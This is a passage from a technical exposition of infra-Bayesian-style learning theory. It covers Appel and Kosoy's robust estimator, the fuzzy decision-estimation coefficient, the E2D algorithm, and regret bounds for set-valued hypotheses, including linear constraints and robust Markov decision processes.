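The first inequality drops the reserve, which only makes F smaller. The second depends on the set being convex, so that every mixture of μ_B and θ is also in the set. Since μ_B is the member nearest to the forecast, moving from it towards θ can't reduce the distance to the forecast. The rate of change of that distance at μ_B is therefore not negative, and writing this out gives the inequality. It holds for whichever θ in the set the adversary chooses.

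In each round, then, the expected value of 1/F divided by 1 − D² is at most 1. The same is true of the product of these ratios over all rounds, so with probability at least 1 − δ the product is no greater than 1/δ. Taking logarithms, and using the fact that −ln(1 − x) is at least x,

Σ ln F ≥ Σ D² − ln(1/δ).

RUE starts the bettor for each hypothesis in the class H with wealth 1/(2|H|), where |H| is the number of hypotheses. Its wealth can't exceed 1, so the left side is at most ln(2|H|). This gives Appel and Kosoy's bound,

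Σ D² ≤ ln(2|H|/δ).

The bound doesn't depend on the number of rounds. With 1,000 hypotheses and δ at 0.01, the total squared error is at most 12.2, even over a million rounds, and a million hypotheses would raise this only to 19.1. With 1,000 hypotheses, the squared error can therefore exceed 0.1 in at most 122 rounds. Appel and Kosoy note that the bound is close to the one for Bayesian updating with ordinary hypotheses, so set-valued hypotheses add little to the error bound at this stage.

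If the agent chooses its actions at random, the bound uses each round's error averaged over the possible actions, weighted by their probabilities. Forecasts for actions the agent never takes may stay wrong, as they may for a Bayesian agent.

The agent learns to make forecasts that respect the true constraints, but it may never find out which hypotheses on its list are true. A bettor's wealth isn't the probability that its hypothesis is true. The hypothesis that permits everything is certainly true, but its bettor never gains or loses, because every forecast is already in its set. A bettor with a true hypothesis stops earning once the forecasts obey its constraint.

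### The pessimistic bettor

A forecast can satisfy every true hypothesis and still mislead the agent about its reward. In Appel and Kosoy's example, a true hypothesis guarantees an arm an average reward of at least 0.7. The arm reliably gives 0.8, but the agent keeps forecasting 0.9. The forecast is inside the permitted set, so its error is zero. If another arm is guaranteed to give 0.85, an agent that believes the forecast will choose the wrong arm in every round.

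Ordinary hypotheses don't have this problem, because a forecast close to a single true distribution also gives nearly the right expected reward. With set-valued hypotheses, the agent has to control its optimism separately. RUE does this with a pessimistic bettor, which starts with almost half of all the wealth and always bets that the reward will be lower than forecast. After each round, the market multiplies its wealth by

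1 + ε × (forecast reward − actual reward),

where ε is √(ln 2/T) for a run of at least three rounds. The market also adds a term to the sum it minimises in step 1, equal to the pessimist's wealth times ε times the forecast reward. Among forecasts that fit the hypotheses equally well, this favours the one with the lowest reward.

With 10,000 rounds, ε is about 0.0083. If the forecast stayed at 0.9 and the reward at 0.8, the pessimist's wealth would double about every 830 rounds. But the pessimist started with almost half of the total wealth, so its share can't double much more than once, and the forecasts must come down.

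The same reasoning gives the general bound. The logarithm of the pessimist's wealth can rise by no more than about ln 2. Since ln(1 + x) is at least x − x² for x between −0.5 and 0.5, the total excess of forecast over actual reward is at most (ln 2)/ε + εT, which equals 2√(T ln 2) for the chosen ε. Allowing for chance in the actions and rewards, Appel and Kosoy prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, the total over-optimism is at most

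√T × (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))).

With δ = 0.01, that is 470 points over 10,000 rounds and 4,700 over a million (less than 0.005 points per round).

A simpler method, such as forecasting the average of past rewards, can do much worse. Suppose the arm pays 0.9 for the first half of a million rounds and 0.7 for the second. The average is correct in the first half but falls slowly in the second, so the forecasts overestimate the total reward by about 69,000. Doubling the number of rounds doubles this excess, but the bound for RUE grows only by a factor of about 1.4.

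### Infinitely many hypotheses

The error bound depends on the number of hypotheses, so it gives no guarantee for a class with an unknown constant that can take any value in a range. For example, the agent may know that the second bit matches the first with some fixed probability θ, but not know the value of θ. Each θ between 0 and 1 is a separate hypothesis, so the class has infinitely many.

Running RUE on a finite grid of values, the obvious solution, leaves every hypothesis slightly false if the real θ lies between two grid points. The argument about the bettor's profits then fails, because it requires the real distribution to be in the set.

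Appel and Kosoy solve this by widening the sets. They choose the smallest collection of hypotheses such that every hypothesis in the class is within Hellinger distance ε of one of them for every action. (This ε is unrelated to the pessimist's.) The size of the collection is the covering number N(H, ε). They then enlarge each chosen set to include every distribution within ε of it. The true hypothesis is within ε of some hypothesis in the collection, so the enlarged version of that one is also true. Widening an ordinary hypothesis this way would turn it into a set, and they point out that the usual proof for ordinary hypotheses works differently.

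Widening allows forecasts that are slightly outside the original set. For a finite set of outcomes, the total squared error is therefore at most

2 ln(2N(H, ε)/δ) + 8Tε²,

and the designer can choose the ε that makes this smallest. A finer grid lowers the second term but needs more hypotheses.

In the example with an unknown θ and 10,000 rounds, the best ε is about 0.0035. A grid of 158 values of θ is enough, and the bound is about 22 at the 99 per cent level. For a million rounds, the grid needs about 1,570 values, but the bound rises only to 26. In general, the bound grows with the product of the logarithm of T and the dimension of the class, which is roughly its number of unknown constants. The bound on over-optimism doesn't change, since it doesn't depend on the number of hypotheses.

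### Earlier forecasting markets

The idea of forecasting by making bets unprofitable comes from Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk's game-theoretic probability, which expresses laws of probability as games. A player called Forecaster announces probabilities, Skeptic bets against them, and Reality chooses the outcomes. According to *Competitive on-line learning with a convex loss function*, such a law typically states that Skeptic can bet in a way that never risks bankruptcy and makes him very rich if the law fails.

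*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2005) turns these laws into forecasting methods. If Skeptic's strategy is continuous, Forecaster can announce probabilities that prevent it from making money, whatever Reality does. In the simplest case, Forecaster's probability p for a single event is the price of a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens. Skeptic buys S(p) tickets, or sells them if S(p) is negative. If S(p) is positive at every price, Forecaster sets p to 1, and the tickets can't pay more than they cost. If S(p) is negative at every price, Forecaster sets p to 0, and Skeptic sells the tickets for nothing. Otherwise, because S is continuous, S(p) is zero at some price, and Forecaster chooses that price. *Predictions as statements and decisions* gives a more general version, found by Takemura in 2004, that covers many kinds of outcome and lets Skeptic reveal his bets one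 round at a time.

*Logical Induction* (2016) applied a similar method to mathematics. A reasoner with limited computing power can't tell at once which mathematical statements are provable, so it gives them probabilities, which are the prices in a market. The traders are programs that run in polynomial time. A shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), gives the intuition. If the prices kept missing a pattern that some fast program could identify, a trader could use the pattern to exploit the market, so the prices must eventually reflect it.

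Kosoy extended the method to set-valued hypotheses in the 2017 paper on incomplete models. If the forecast lies outside a closed convex set of distributions, some bet has a higher expected payout under every distribution in the set than under the forecast. For the copying rule, the bet could be a ticket that pays 1 if the bits match. If the forecast gives a match a probability of 0.8, the ticket costs 0.8 and earns a sure profit of 0.2 if the rule is true. Kosoy gives each model a set of gamblers that make such bets, and uses a fixed-point theorem to show that there are always prices at which the gamblers as a whole make no profit.

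Forecasts in the 2017 paper cover the whole future. In the copied-bit example, the forecast probability of a match tends to one for both the next pair and the pair a thousand rounds later. Kosoy notes that an existing method called sleeping experts would handle this example if only the next observation mattered. A sleeping expert makes forecasts only in some rounds, so one could forecast just the second bit of each pair. But that method doesn't cover constraints on part of an observation, such as a rule that the next symbol will be odd when symbols range from 0 to 3.

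Appel and Kosoy credit all three lines of work as inspiration for their estimator, RUE. It forecasts only one round at a time, but it allows for the agent's actions and limits the total error after any number of rounds, whereas the 2017 theorem doesn't bound how long the forecasts take to converge.

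## How should the agent act while the constraints are still unknown?

The Robust Universal Estimator forecasts the outcome of every action but doesn't choose one. An agent that always takes the action with the best forecast may never test its forecasts for the others. To find out whether another action is better than forecast, the agent has to try it, and it loses reward if the forecast was right. The decision-estimation coefficient measures how much reward an agent has to risk in this way. Appel and Kosoy extended it to set-valued hypotheses and adapted an algorithm that uses it to choose actions.

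The earlier example with actions A and B shows the problem. Hypothesis 1 guarantees an average reward of 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, while hypothesis 2 guarantees 0.8 for B and makes no guarantee for A. Suppose every reward is 0 or 1, and the agent currently forecasts an average of 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B. If hypothesis 2 is true and A's average reward is 0.6, an agent that always plays A gets an average of 0.2 less per round than hypothesis 2 guarantees for B, and no outcome ever contradicts its forecasts.

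### Regret against information

The coefficient began as the value of a game, which Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, defined for ordinary hypotheses. The learner chooses a probability distribution p over actions. An opponent who knows p then chooses a hypothesis M from the class. The learner tries to make the following quantity low, and the opponent tries to make it high:

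E_p[max f^M − f^M(a) − γ · D²(M̂(a), M(a))].

Here f^M(a) is the expected reward of action a under M, max f^M is the highest expected reward of any action, M̂ is the current forecast and D is the Hellinger distance. The number γ sets how much regret the agent will accept for each unit of squared distance.

If the value of this game is low, the agent can randomise its actions so that, whichever hypothesis is true, it either loses little reward or often plays actions whose outcomes should differ from the forecast. Those outcomes will help the estimator correct the forecast, so the second case can't last long.

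Two years later, Foster, Golowich and Han (2023), in *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient*, replaced the price with a limit:

min over p of max over M of {max f^M − E_p f^M(a) : E_p D²(M̂(a), M(a)) ≤ ε²}.

For each p, the opponent may now use only hypotheses that are hard to tell from the forecast when the agent acts according to p. The coefficient is the regret under the worst of these hypotheses, for the p that makes it lowest. (Both papers use a squared distance twice as large as the one here, which changes only the constants.)

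Suppose there are ten arms, and the forecast gives each a probability of ½ of paying 1. Under each hypothesis, one arm instead pays with probability ½ + Δ, where Δ is at most ½. The agent has no reason to favour any arm, so it does best to pick one uniformly at random. The squared distance between the two probabilities is about Δ²/2. Since the agent plays the better arm a tenth of the time, the average squared distance is about Δ²/20. With ε = 0.01, the hypotheses within the limit are those with Δ up to about 0.045, and the coefficient for this forecast is about 0.04.

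If the agent saw all ten arms' rewards in every round, the average would be Δ²/2 whichever arm it played. The largest Δ within the limit would then be about 0.014 and the coefficient about 0.013. When the agent sees only one arm's reward per round, the coefficient grows with the square root of the number of arms. Seeing all the rewards removes nearly all of that growth.

An agent can also learn from information other than the average reward. In an example from Foster and colleagues, the later digits of the best arm's rewards encode that arm's number, which hardly affects their average. An agent can find this arm by trying each arm about once, after which its regret stops growing. A coefficient that compared only average rewards would not capture this information. In problems with states, an action can be a policy for a whole episode, and the outcome can be the full record of that episode.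 Foster and colleagues point out that the number of episodes needed to learn can be exponential in episode length if the agent sees only total rewards, but is polynomial if it also sees the states.

### Three changes for set-valued hypotheses

A set-valued hypothesis can imitate the forecast if the set of distributions it permits contains one close to the forecast. Appel and Kosoy therefore measure distance only from the forecast to the set, as their estimator does. A hypothesis that permits every distribution then always stays within the distance limit, but this usually does no harm, because its maximin value is so low that the agent can easily earn it.

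Appel and Kosoy also change how the coefficient counts reward. For a set-valued hypothesis, f^M(a) is only the worst-case value of an action, and the actual reward may be much higher. Suppose hypothesis 1 is true and B gives a reward of 0.9. An agent that plays B gets 0.3 more than the maximin value of 0.6, but the formula above would give a regret of 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, because it uses B's worst-case value of 0.3. The agent doesn't know B's true reward, so they replace f^M(a) with the agent's forecast reward, f^M̂(a). If the forecast is too optimistic, the real regret is higher than the coefficient implies, and they account for the difference separately.

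The last change replaces the hard limit on distance with a soft one. With a hard limit, the coefficient excludes a hypothesis that is even slightly too far away. The estimator's total squared error over T rounds can be as large as Tε², so the true hypothesis could stay just beyond the limit for nearly all T rounds, with no bound on the agent's regret against it. Foster and colleagues found an algorithm for ordinary hypotheses whose regret scales with the hard-limit coefficient, but Appel and Kosoy report that it didn't generalise well to sets.

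In their version, the opponent gives each hypothesis a weight μ(M) of at least zero, and the weights sum to at most one. The limit applies to the weighted average of the squared distances. A hypothesis at a squared distance of 2ε² can then have a weight of one half, and half of the regret against it counts. Appel and Kosoy call the result the fuzzy decision-estimation coefficient:

dec(ε, M̂) = min over p of max over μ of {Σ μ(M) · (max f^M − E_p f^M̂(a)) : Σ μ(M) · E_p D²(M̂(a) → M(a)) ≤ ε²}.

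The agent randomises its actions to make its worst weighted regret as low as possible. The opponent can put its full weight on a hypothesis that the agent's actions would barely distinguish from the forecast. The easier a hypothesis is to distinguish, the less weight the opponent can give it.

In the two-action example, the forecast satisfies hypothesis 1, so its distance from that hypothesis is zero. Hypothesis 2 places no constraint on A, so the agent can test it only by playing B. The squared distance from the forecast of 0.3 for B to the nearest permitted value, 0.8, is about 0.136. The table shows the results for different probabilities of playing B when ε = 0.01. The opponent puts as much weight as it can on hypothesis 2 and the rest on hypothesis 1.

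| Chance of playing B | Forecast reward given up | Largest weight on hypothesis 2 | Worst weighted regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.200 |
| 0.1% | 0.0003 | 0.74 | 0.147 |
| 2.2% | 0.0066 | 0.033 | 0.013 |
| 10% | 0.03 | 0.007 | 0.031 |
| 100% | 0.3 | 0.0007 | 0.300 |

The best choice is to play B about 2.2 per cent of the time, which makes the coefficient for this forecast 0.013. With a hard limit, the agent would play B only about 0.07 per cent of the time, just enough to push hypothesis 2 beyond the limit, after which the coefficient would no longer depend on it.

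The coefficient of a whole class, dec(ε), is the highest value of dec(ε, M̂) over all forecasts M̂. It has to cover forecasts that match no hypothesis, because an estimator's forecast is usually a compromise among several. Appel and Kosoy prove that it is enough to consider forecasts with a single distribution for each action. If a forecast gives a set of distributions for an action, replacing the set with its member that has the lowest expected reward keeps the forecast reward the same and moves no hypothesis farther away, so the coefficient can't fall.

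The soft limit also brings back the weight γ from the original game. For each γ, take the γ-weighted coefficient, or zero if it is negative, and add γε². Under a mild condition on the class, the fuzzy coefficient for a forecast equals the lowest value of this sum over all γ. In the ordinary theory, Foster and colleagues show that this lowest value is only an upper bound on the coefficient with a hard limit. With the fuzzy coefficient, ε determines γ, so the agent doesn't need a separate rule for setting it.

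### Estimations to Decisions

The 2021 paper also introduced an algorithm that turns any forecasting method, or estimator, into a way of choosing actions. In Appel and Kosoy's version, called Estimations to Decisions (E2D), the designer first fixes the number of rounds T and a small failure probability δ. The estimator must have a known bound β such that, for any true hypothesis, the total squared distance between its forecasts and that hypothesis stays below β with probability at least 1 − δ. The algorithm sets ε² to β/T, the average squared distance this bound allows per round. Each round has four steps.

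1. The estimator forecasts the outcome of every action.
2. The agent finds the distribution p that achieves the fuzzy coefficient for this forecast and the hypotheses it still has.
3. The agent draws an action from p and sees the outcome.
4. For every hypothesis, the agent adds the round's expected squared distance from the forecast to a running total, and it discards the hypotheses whose total exceeds β.

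A true hypothesis survives all T rounds with probability at least 1 − δ. A false hypothesis can also survive if the forecasts never differ much from what it permits.

Suppose the two-action example runs for 130,000 rounds with δ = 1/T. With the Robust Universal Estimator, β is then about 13.2 and ε is about 0.01. Suppose also that hypothesis 1 is true and that the forecasts of 0.6 and 0.3 are right from the start. Each round adds about 0.003 to the total for hypothesis 2, so the agent discards that hypothesis after about 4,350 rounds. By then it has played B about 97 times and lost about 29 points by doing so. After that, it always plays A.

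If hypothesis 2 is true instead, the forecast for B can't stay at 0.3 for more than about 4,350 rounds, except with probability δ, because its total error would then exceed β. While the forecast is wrong, the agent loses fewer than 900 points if A yields 0.6 points per round.

For any class of hypotheses, Appel and Kosoy's main theorem bounds the regret of E2D against every hypothesis M in the class:

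REG(E2D, M, T) ≤ 2T · dec(ε) + α + 2Tδ.

Here α is the estimator's bound on its total over-optimism, which holds with probability at least 1 − δ.

The proof splits the regret against M in each round into two parts:

(max f^M − forecast reward) + (forecast reward − actual reward),

with both rewards averaged over the agent's choice of action. The part on the right is the over-optimism, and over all rounds it adds up to at most α.

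To bound the part on the left, let d² be the average squared distance from the forecast to M in that round. If d² is at most ε², the opponent could have put its full weight on M, so this part of the regret is at most dec(ε). If d² is larger, the opponent could still have given M a weight of ε²/d². The weighted regret is then at most dec(ε), so the regret itself is at most dec(ε) · d²/ε². In both cases it is no more than

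dec(ε) · (1 + d²/ε²).

Over T rounds, the 1 in the brackets contributes T · dec(ε). The squared distances add up to at most β, which equals Tε², so the fraction contributes at most another T · dec(ε). This step needs the soft limit, which lets regret grow only in proportion to an error whose total is bounded. The bounds on error and on over-optimism each fail with probability at most δ, and a failure loses at most T points, which gives the term 2Tδ.

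To see how large the bound is, suppose a class has 100 hypotheses and a coefficient equal to ε, and set δ to 1/T. The Robust Universal Estimator then has β = ln(200T). The term 2Tδ adds 2 points to the total in the table.

| Rounds | ε | 2T · dec(ε) | Over-optimism | Total | Per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.110 | 221 | 170 | 393 | 0.39 |
| 10,000 | 0.038 | 762 | 596 | 1,360 | 0.14 |
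| 1,000,000 | 0.0044 | 8,744 | 6,922 | 15,668 | 0.016 |

Over 100 rounds the bound would be about 112 points, which is useless because the agent can't lose more than 100. Over-optimism makes up more than two-fifths of the total in every row. The number of hypotheses matters much less. Increasing it from 100 to 10,000 would raise the bound for a million rounds by only about 6 per cent if the coefficient stayed the same. But the coefficient often wouldn't stay the same, because adding hypotheses to a class can raise it and never lowers it. In the example with ten arms, the coefficient was already about 4ε for one forecast.

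The designer has to know T in advance to set ε. A standard way to avoid this is to run the algorithm for one round, then restart it for two, then for four, and so on. Appel and Kosoy note that this gives comparable performance.

### How much regret is unavoidable

When β grows only logarithmically, ε is about 1/√T, apart from logarithmic factors. If the coefficient shrinks like ε^s, with s between 0 and 1, the upper bound grows like T^(1 − s/2). For example, the bound grows like √T when the coefficient is of order ε, and like T^(3/4) when it is of order √ε.

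Foster and colleagues proved that no algorithm can do much better for ordinary hypotheses. Every algorithm has a regret of at least roughly T times the coefficient with a hard limit, with ε set to about 1/√T, under some hypothesis in the class. This is because T rounds of data can't reliably separate two hypotheses whose average squared distance is below about 1/T, so the agent behaves similarly under both. If the two hypotheses require different actions, it does badly under at least one.

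Appel and Kosoy prove a weaker lower bound for set-valued hypotheses. In their argument, the environment imitates a forecast as closely as the true hypothesis permits. The agent's behaviour can still differ from its behaviour under the forecast by an amount of order √(T ln T) · ε. The proof subtracts this amount from the coefficient, so ε must be small enough to keep the result positive. If the coefficient is √ε, then ε must be about 1/T rather than 1/√T, which gives a regret of T · √(1/T) = √T. If the coefficient is ε, the subtracted amount is always larger, and the proof gives no bound.

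The table compares the growth rates, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, for classes where the cost of estimation is small.

| Order of the coefficient | Upper bound | Lower bound, ordinary hypotheses | Lower bound, set-valued hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | T^(1/2) | None |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

For a coefficient of order ε^(1/2), the upper and lower bounds for set-valued hypotheses differ by a factor of about 30 over a million rounds. By the same calculation, a coefficient of order ε^(2/3) gives a lower bound that doesn't grow with T.

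Despite the missing bound in the first row, regret can't always be lower than √T, because ordinary bandits are a special case and their worst-case regret is always at least of that order. It is still unknown how fast an agent can learn many of the classes whose sets are larger.

The two bounds determine which classes an agent can learn at a power-law rate, meaning that some algorithm keeps its regret against every hypothesis below a constant times T^q, for some q less than 1. E2D does this if the coefficient shrinks at least as fast as some positive power of ε, and the estimator's total error and over-optimism grow no faster than some power of T with an exponent below 1. No algorithm can do it if the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every positive power of ε, as 1/ln(1/ε) does. Regret per round might still tend to zero for a class with that coefficient, but halving E2D's bound on it would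 require squaring the number of rounds, from a thousand to a million, and halving it again would require a trillion. Appel and Kosoy say that their bounds are not tight but are enough to characterise this kind of learnability.

The condition on the estimator is a restriction because the estimator's error appears in the upper bound but not in the lower one. The ordinary theory has the same gap. Foster and colleagues show that adding observations unrelated to the hypotheses leaves the coefficient unchanged, but an estimator that forecasts whole outcomes still has to forecast those observations. *A Complete Characterization of Learnability for Stochastic Noisy Bandits* (2024) studies an extreme case, bandits whose rewards can have any kind of noise. Estimating the full distribution of rewards then gives no useful guarantee, so a bound that depends on it can't determine which of these bandits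 are learnable. In *Assouad, Fano, and Le Cam with Interaction* (2024), Chen, Foster and colleagues include the difficulty of estimation in the lower bound through a further measure, the fractional covering number. For convex classes of ordinary hypotheses, the upper and lower bounds then match up to polynomial factors.

Set-valued hypotheses can avoid part of the problem by letting the designer leave the noise unspecified. Kosoy and Pathak do this when they rewrite a standard linear bandit in their framework. Each hypothesis fixes the average reward of every arm and permits all distributions with that average. The agent no longer has to learn the noise distribution, and the regret benchmark stays the same because it depends only on the averages.

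## Which classes of constraints can be learned, and how fast?

With finitely many actions, an agent can keep its maximin regret to about √T over T rounds, even if its class contains every possible set-valued hypothesis. With infinitely many actions, this is possible only for some classes. These include hypotheses made of linear equations, if the outcomes reveal enough about the constraints, and robust decision processes with finitely many states. It fails for some other classes because almost every action hides the constraint that matters.

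### Finitely many arms

Maximin regret against a true hypothesis is never higher than best-in-hindsight regret, so Exp3's bound carries over unchanged. With K arms and any true hypothesis M,

expected total of Exp3 ≥ T · max f^M − √(2TK ln K).

This covers the class of all set-valued hypotheses over K arms, and the size of the class doesn't appear in the bound.

Exp3 can also match the guarantee of a random mixture of arms, provided that the environment fixes its response to every arm before the agent's random draw. This is because the best single arm in hindsight earns at least as much as any average of the arms. In the urn with 40 to 60 red balls, choosing between the two bets by coin toss raises the guarantee from $40 to $50. Over 10,000 draws, Exp3 earns at least $48 per draw on average, even though the coin toss is not one of its arms.

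### A line that turns with the arm

One of Kosoy's examples has infinitely many arms and three possible outcomes. A distribution over the outcomes is a point in an equilateral triangle with one corner for each outcome. The distributions permitted for each arm form a straight line through the triangle's centre, the point where all three outcomes are equally likely. The line's angle depends on the arm.

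Suppose outcome 1 gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. If the triangle has a height of 1, the expected reward at any point is its height above the side opposite corner 1. The centre has a height of 1/3. A level line through the centre stays at that height, but a tilted one also includes lower points.

| Tilt of the line | Worst-case value of the arm |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0.333 |
| 10° | 0.258 |
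| 20° | 0.156 |
| 30° or more | 0 |

The best guarantee is therefore 1/3, and the agent gets it by finding the arm that makes the line level. Suppose each arm is an angle x and the line's tilt is x − θ, where θ is an unknown constant. Each value of θ is a separate hypothesis.

Exp3 can handle this example with 90 arms spaced two degrees apart. One of them is within a degree of the best arm, and that arm guarantees at least 0.326. Over a million rounds, the agent's regret is at most about 28,500 against that arm and 35,000 against the best arm, out of a possible 333,000. This holds even if the rewards of neighbouring arms differ wildly in any one round, as long as their guarantees are similar.

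A grid stops working when each arm has many settings. Ten settings with ten values each make ten billion arms, so the agent needs a class in which playing one arm gives it information about the others.

### Constraints as linear equations

Kosoy studied such a class in a thesis, a version of which appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025. A hypothesis is a vector z with Z coordinates. It permits a distribution P for the arm x if

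F(x, z, P) = 0,

where F is a known function whose value is a list of W numbers, so there are W equations. F must be linear in P when x and z are fixed, and linear in z when x and P are fixed. Mathematicians call such a function bilinear in z and P. It may depend on the arm in a complicated way.

In the turning-line example, let h = P(1) − 1/3 be the height of P above the centre and k = (P(2) − P(3))/√3 its sideways distance from the centre. P lies on the line for arm x if

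cos θ · (h cos x − k sin x) + sin θ · (h sin x + k cos x) = 0.

This is linear in the vector z = (cos θ, sin θ), so Z is 2 and W is 1. In the traffic example, z can be (θ₁, θ₂, 1), where θ₁ and θ₂ are the expected numbers of leisure and cross-road trips. This gives three coordinates and two equations. Ordinary linear bandits, which fix each arm's average reward as a linear function of the arm, also belong to this class.

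The set of hypotheses must be closed and bounded, and each hypothesis must allow at least one distribution for every arm. The agent knows F and the reward function but not z.

Because the equations are linear in P, the agent can test a hypothesis against an average. Even if the environment uses a different permitted distribution in every round, the average of those distributions still satisfies the equations. After τ rounds with the same arm, the average of the observed outcomes differs from this average distribution only by chance, by an amount of order 1/√τ. Because the equations are also linear in z, the observed average gives linear equations for the unknown constants.

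### Acting on the most favourable hypothesis

Kosoy's IUCB algorithm works in cycles and adapts a well-known strategy for ordinary bandits, in which the agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis the data still allow.

1. From the hypotheses not yet ruled out, the agent picks the one with the highest maximin value, and the arm that achieves this value.
2. It plays this arm repeatedly and keeps a running average of the outcomes.
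3. It stops when the average is farther from what the hypothesis permits than chance would explain.
4. It rules out every hypothesis whose equations the average clearly violates, and starts a new cycle.

Suppose the agent in the turning-line example starts with a hypothesis in which its arm makes the line level, but the line is actually tilted by 20 degrees. If the environment responds with the worst permitted distribution, outcome 1 comes up about 16 times in 100 rounds, not the 33 expected under the hypothesis. The tilt of the line through the centre and the observed average is then within about three degrees of the true tilt. With an error of that size, the agent loses only about 0.02 points per round after it changes arms.

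If the environment stays at the centre, the agent cannot detect the tilt, but it earns 1/3 and loses nothing. If the environment instead alternates between points above and below the level line so that they cancel out, the agent does not rule out the false hypothesis, but its average reward is again 1/3.

The agent loses the most when the shortfall in reward is of intermediate size. If the environment keeps the average reward 0.001 below 1/3, the agent needs on the order of a million rounds to notice, and loses about 1,000 points by then. It would notice a larger shortfall sooner, and would lose fewer points to a smaller one over the same period. The worst-case loss over T rounds therefore grows with the square root of T.

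The general proof follows the same reasoning. With high probability, the agent never rejects the true hypothesis, so the hypothesis it chooses guarantees at least as much reward as the true one. While the average outcome stays close to what the chosen hypothesis allows, the average reward can't be far below that guarantee. The total shortfall over a cycle of τ rounds is therefore on the order of √τ. Each rejection also confines the remaining hypotheses to a thin slice of the Z-dimensional hypothesis space, which can happen only a limited number of times. If there are 20 cycles in a million rounds, the square roots of their lengths add up to at most √(20 × 1,000,000), or about 4,500.

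### Two geometric parameters

As Appel and Kosoy summarise it, the regret bound for IUCB is, up to logarithmic factors,

Z² · (1/σ + 1) · R · √(WT).

It contains two quantities, σ and R, that have no counterpart in the ordinary theory of linear bandits. It does not contain the number of arms or the number of outcomes.

The quantity σ is the sine of an angle between the permitted set and the boundary of the space of distributions, which for the triangle consists of its three sides. If a permitted line meets a side at an angle of only one degree, a point on that side can be within 0.01 of the line's extension outside the triangle but 0.57 away from the nearest permitted point. An average outcome at that point would almost satisfy the equation, yet its reward could be far below anything the hypothesis permits. This can't happen in the turning-line example, because a line through the centre never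 meets a side at less than 30 degrees.

R acts like a condition number, which measures how much a calculation magnifies small errors. Suppose a hypothesis fixes both E[b + c] and E[b + 1.01c], where b and c are numbers the agent observes. Subtracting the first expectation from the second and dividing by 0.01 gives E[c], so if the agent knows each expectation to within 0.001, it knows E[c] only to within 0.2. R is therefore large, and the agent may need a great many rounds to detect an important violation.

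If there are few arms, neither parameter can do much harm, because Exp3's bound applies whatever the geometry.

Kosoy also proves that regret grows only with the logarithm of T if a gap separates the best arm from the rest. Suppose every wrong arm yields at least g less reward per round than the optimistic hypothesis predicts. The agent detects the shortfall after about ln T/g² rounds, so a cycle adds regret on the order of ln T/g. Going from a thousand rounds to a million doubles ln T, while √T grows by a factor of about 32.

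This argument needs more than a gap between the arms' worst-case values. An environment may give a wrong arm more than its worst-case reward, keeping it only 1/√T below the best guarantee. The agent can't detect such a small difference within T rounds, and it can lose about √T in total reward by playing that arm.

### When a constraint is only a floor

Kosoy's hypotheses use equations, but a hypothesis that only gives a lower bound on the reward can be much harder to learn. Suppose arms and hypotheses are both vectors of length 1 in n dimensions, and rewards lie between −1 and 1. The hypothesis θ guarantees that arm x has an average reward of at least x · θ, the cosine of the angle between them. The best arm is x = θ, which guarantees an average reward of 1. The agent observes only its reward.

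The environment can give a reward of exactly ½ for every arm at an angle of 60 degrees or more from θ. This satisfies the floor, and the agent learns only that θ is not within 60 degrees of the arm it has just tried. In 100 dimensions, about one arm in 20 million lies within 60 degrees of θ. For some θ, the agent therefore has at most about a 5 per cent chance of finding such an arm in a million rounds. Until it does, it loses half a point per round. If the hypothesis fixed the average reward at exactly x · θ, the agent could work out θ from the rewards of 100 suitable arms.

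Richer feedback can replace the floor on the average reward with an equation. Suppose the agent also sees a number s whose average measures how far the average reward exceeds its floor. The constraint is then E[reward] − L · E[s] = x · θ, where L is a known scale. If L is 1, each arm again gives information about θ, but if L is a million, the average of s is tiny and the agent learns almost nothing beyond what it would learn from the reward alone.

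A large L makes the permitted line nearly parallel to the wall where s = 0. Changing L leaves Z and W the same, so these two numbers alone can't determine how fast the agent learns. The bound must also include some measure of the angle. Kosoy's lower bounds concern special cases and don't give a matching limit for the whole class.

### From Z² to Z

Appel and Kosoy improved the upper bound by replacing Z² with Z. They show that for linear equations and small enough ε, the decision-estimation coefficient satisfies

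dec(ε) ≤ 16 · (1/σ + 1) · R · √(WZ) · ε ln(1/ε).

The estimator's total squared error grows like Z ln T, so the average error per round corresponds to an ε of about √(Z/T), ignoring logarithms. Multiplying the coefficient by T gives

T · (1/σ + 1) · R · √(WZ) · √(Z/T) = (1/σ + 1) · R · Z · √(WT).

One factor of √Z comes from the difficulty of choosing actions and the other from that of estimation. For ten unknown constants, the factor that depends on dimension falls from 100 to 10. The regret bound for ordinary linear bandits is also proportional to the dimension, so allowing sets does not worsen the dependence on dimension.

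The constants are large, however. In the turning-line example, σ is ½, and even with R set to 1, the new bound exceeds the most the agent could lose until more than a billion rounds have passed. The grid of 90 arms has a useful guarantee after a million rounds. The linear theory is valuable because it still applies when a grid would need too many arms, but neither bound realistically predicts performance in small problems.

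### Decision processes with states

Appel and Kosoy also bound the regret for robust Markov decision processes that run in episodes. Each arm is a policy, and they allow randomised policies, so there are infinitely many arms. The processes have S states, A actions and H steps per episode. Appel and Kosoy assume nothing about the shape of the permitted sets beyond the usual closedness and convexity.

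The earlier bound comes from Tian and colleagues, whose game against an opponent with hidden actions is equivalent to a robust decision process.

| | Regret over T episodes, up to logarithmic factors |
|---|---|
| Tian and colleagues | H² · (SA)^(1/3) · T^(2/3) |
| Appel and Kosoy | H · √(S³AT) |

The two bounds rest on different assumptions. Appel and Kosoy require the process to be 1-bounded, meaning that the environment has some permitted way of behaving that keeps the agent's expected remaining reward at or below 1 from every step, state and action onwards. Tian and colleagues don't assume this, which accounts for one of the two factors of H in their bound.

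After removing that factor, the new bound is smaller only if T exceeds about S⁷A, ignoring constants and logarithms. With two actions, this threshold is about 156,000 episodes for five states, 20 million for ten states and 2.6 billion for twenty. The better growth rate in T therefore matters mainly for small processes or very long runs.

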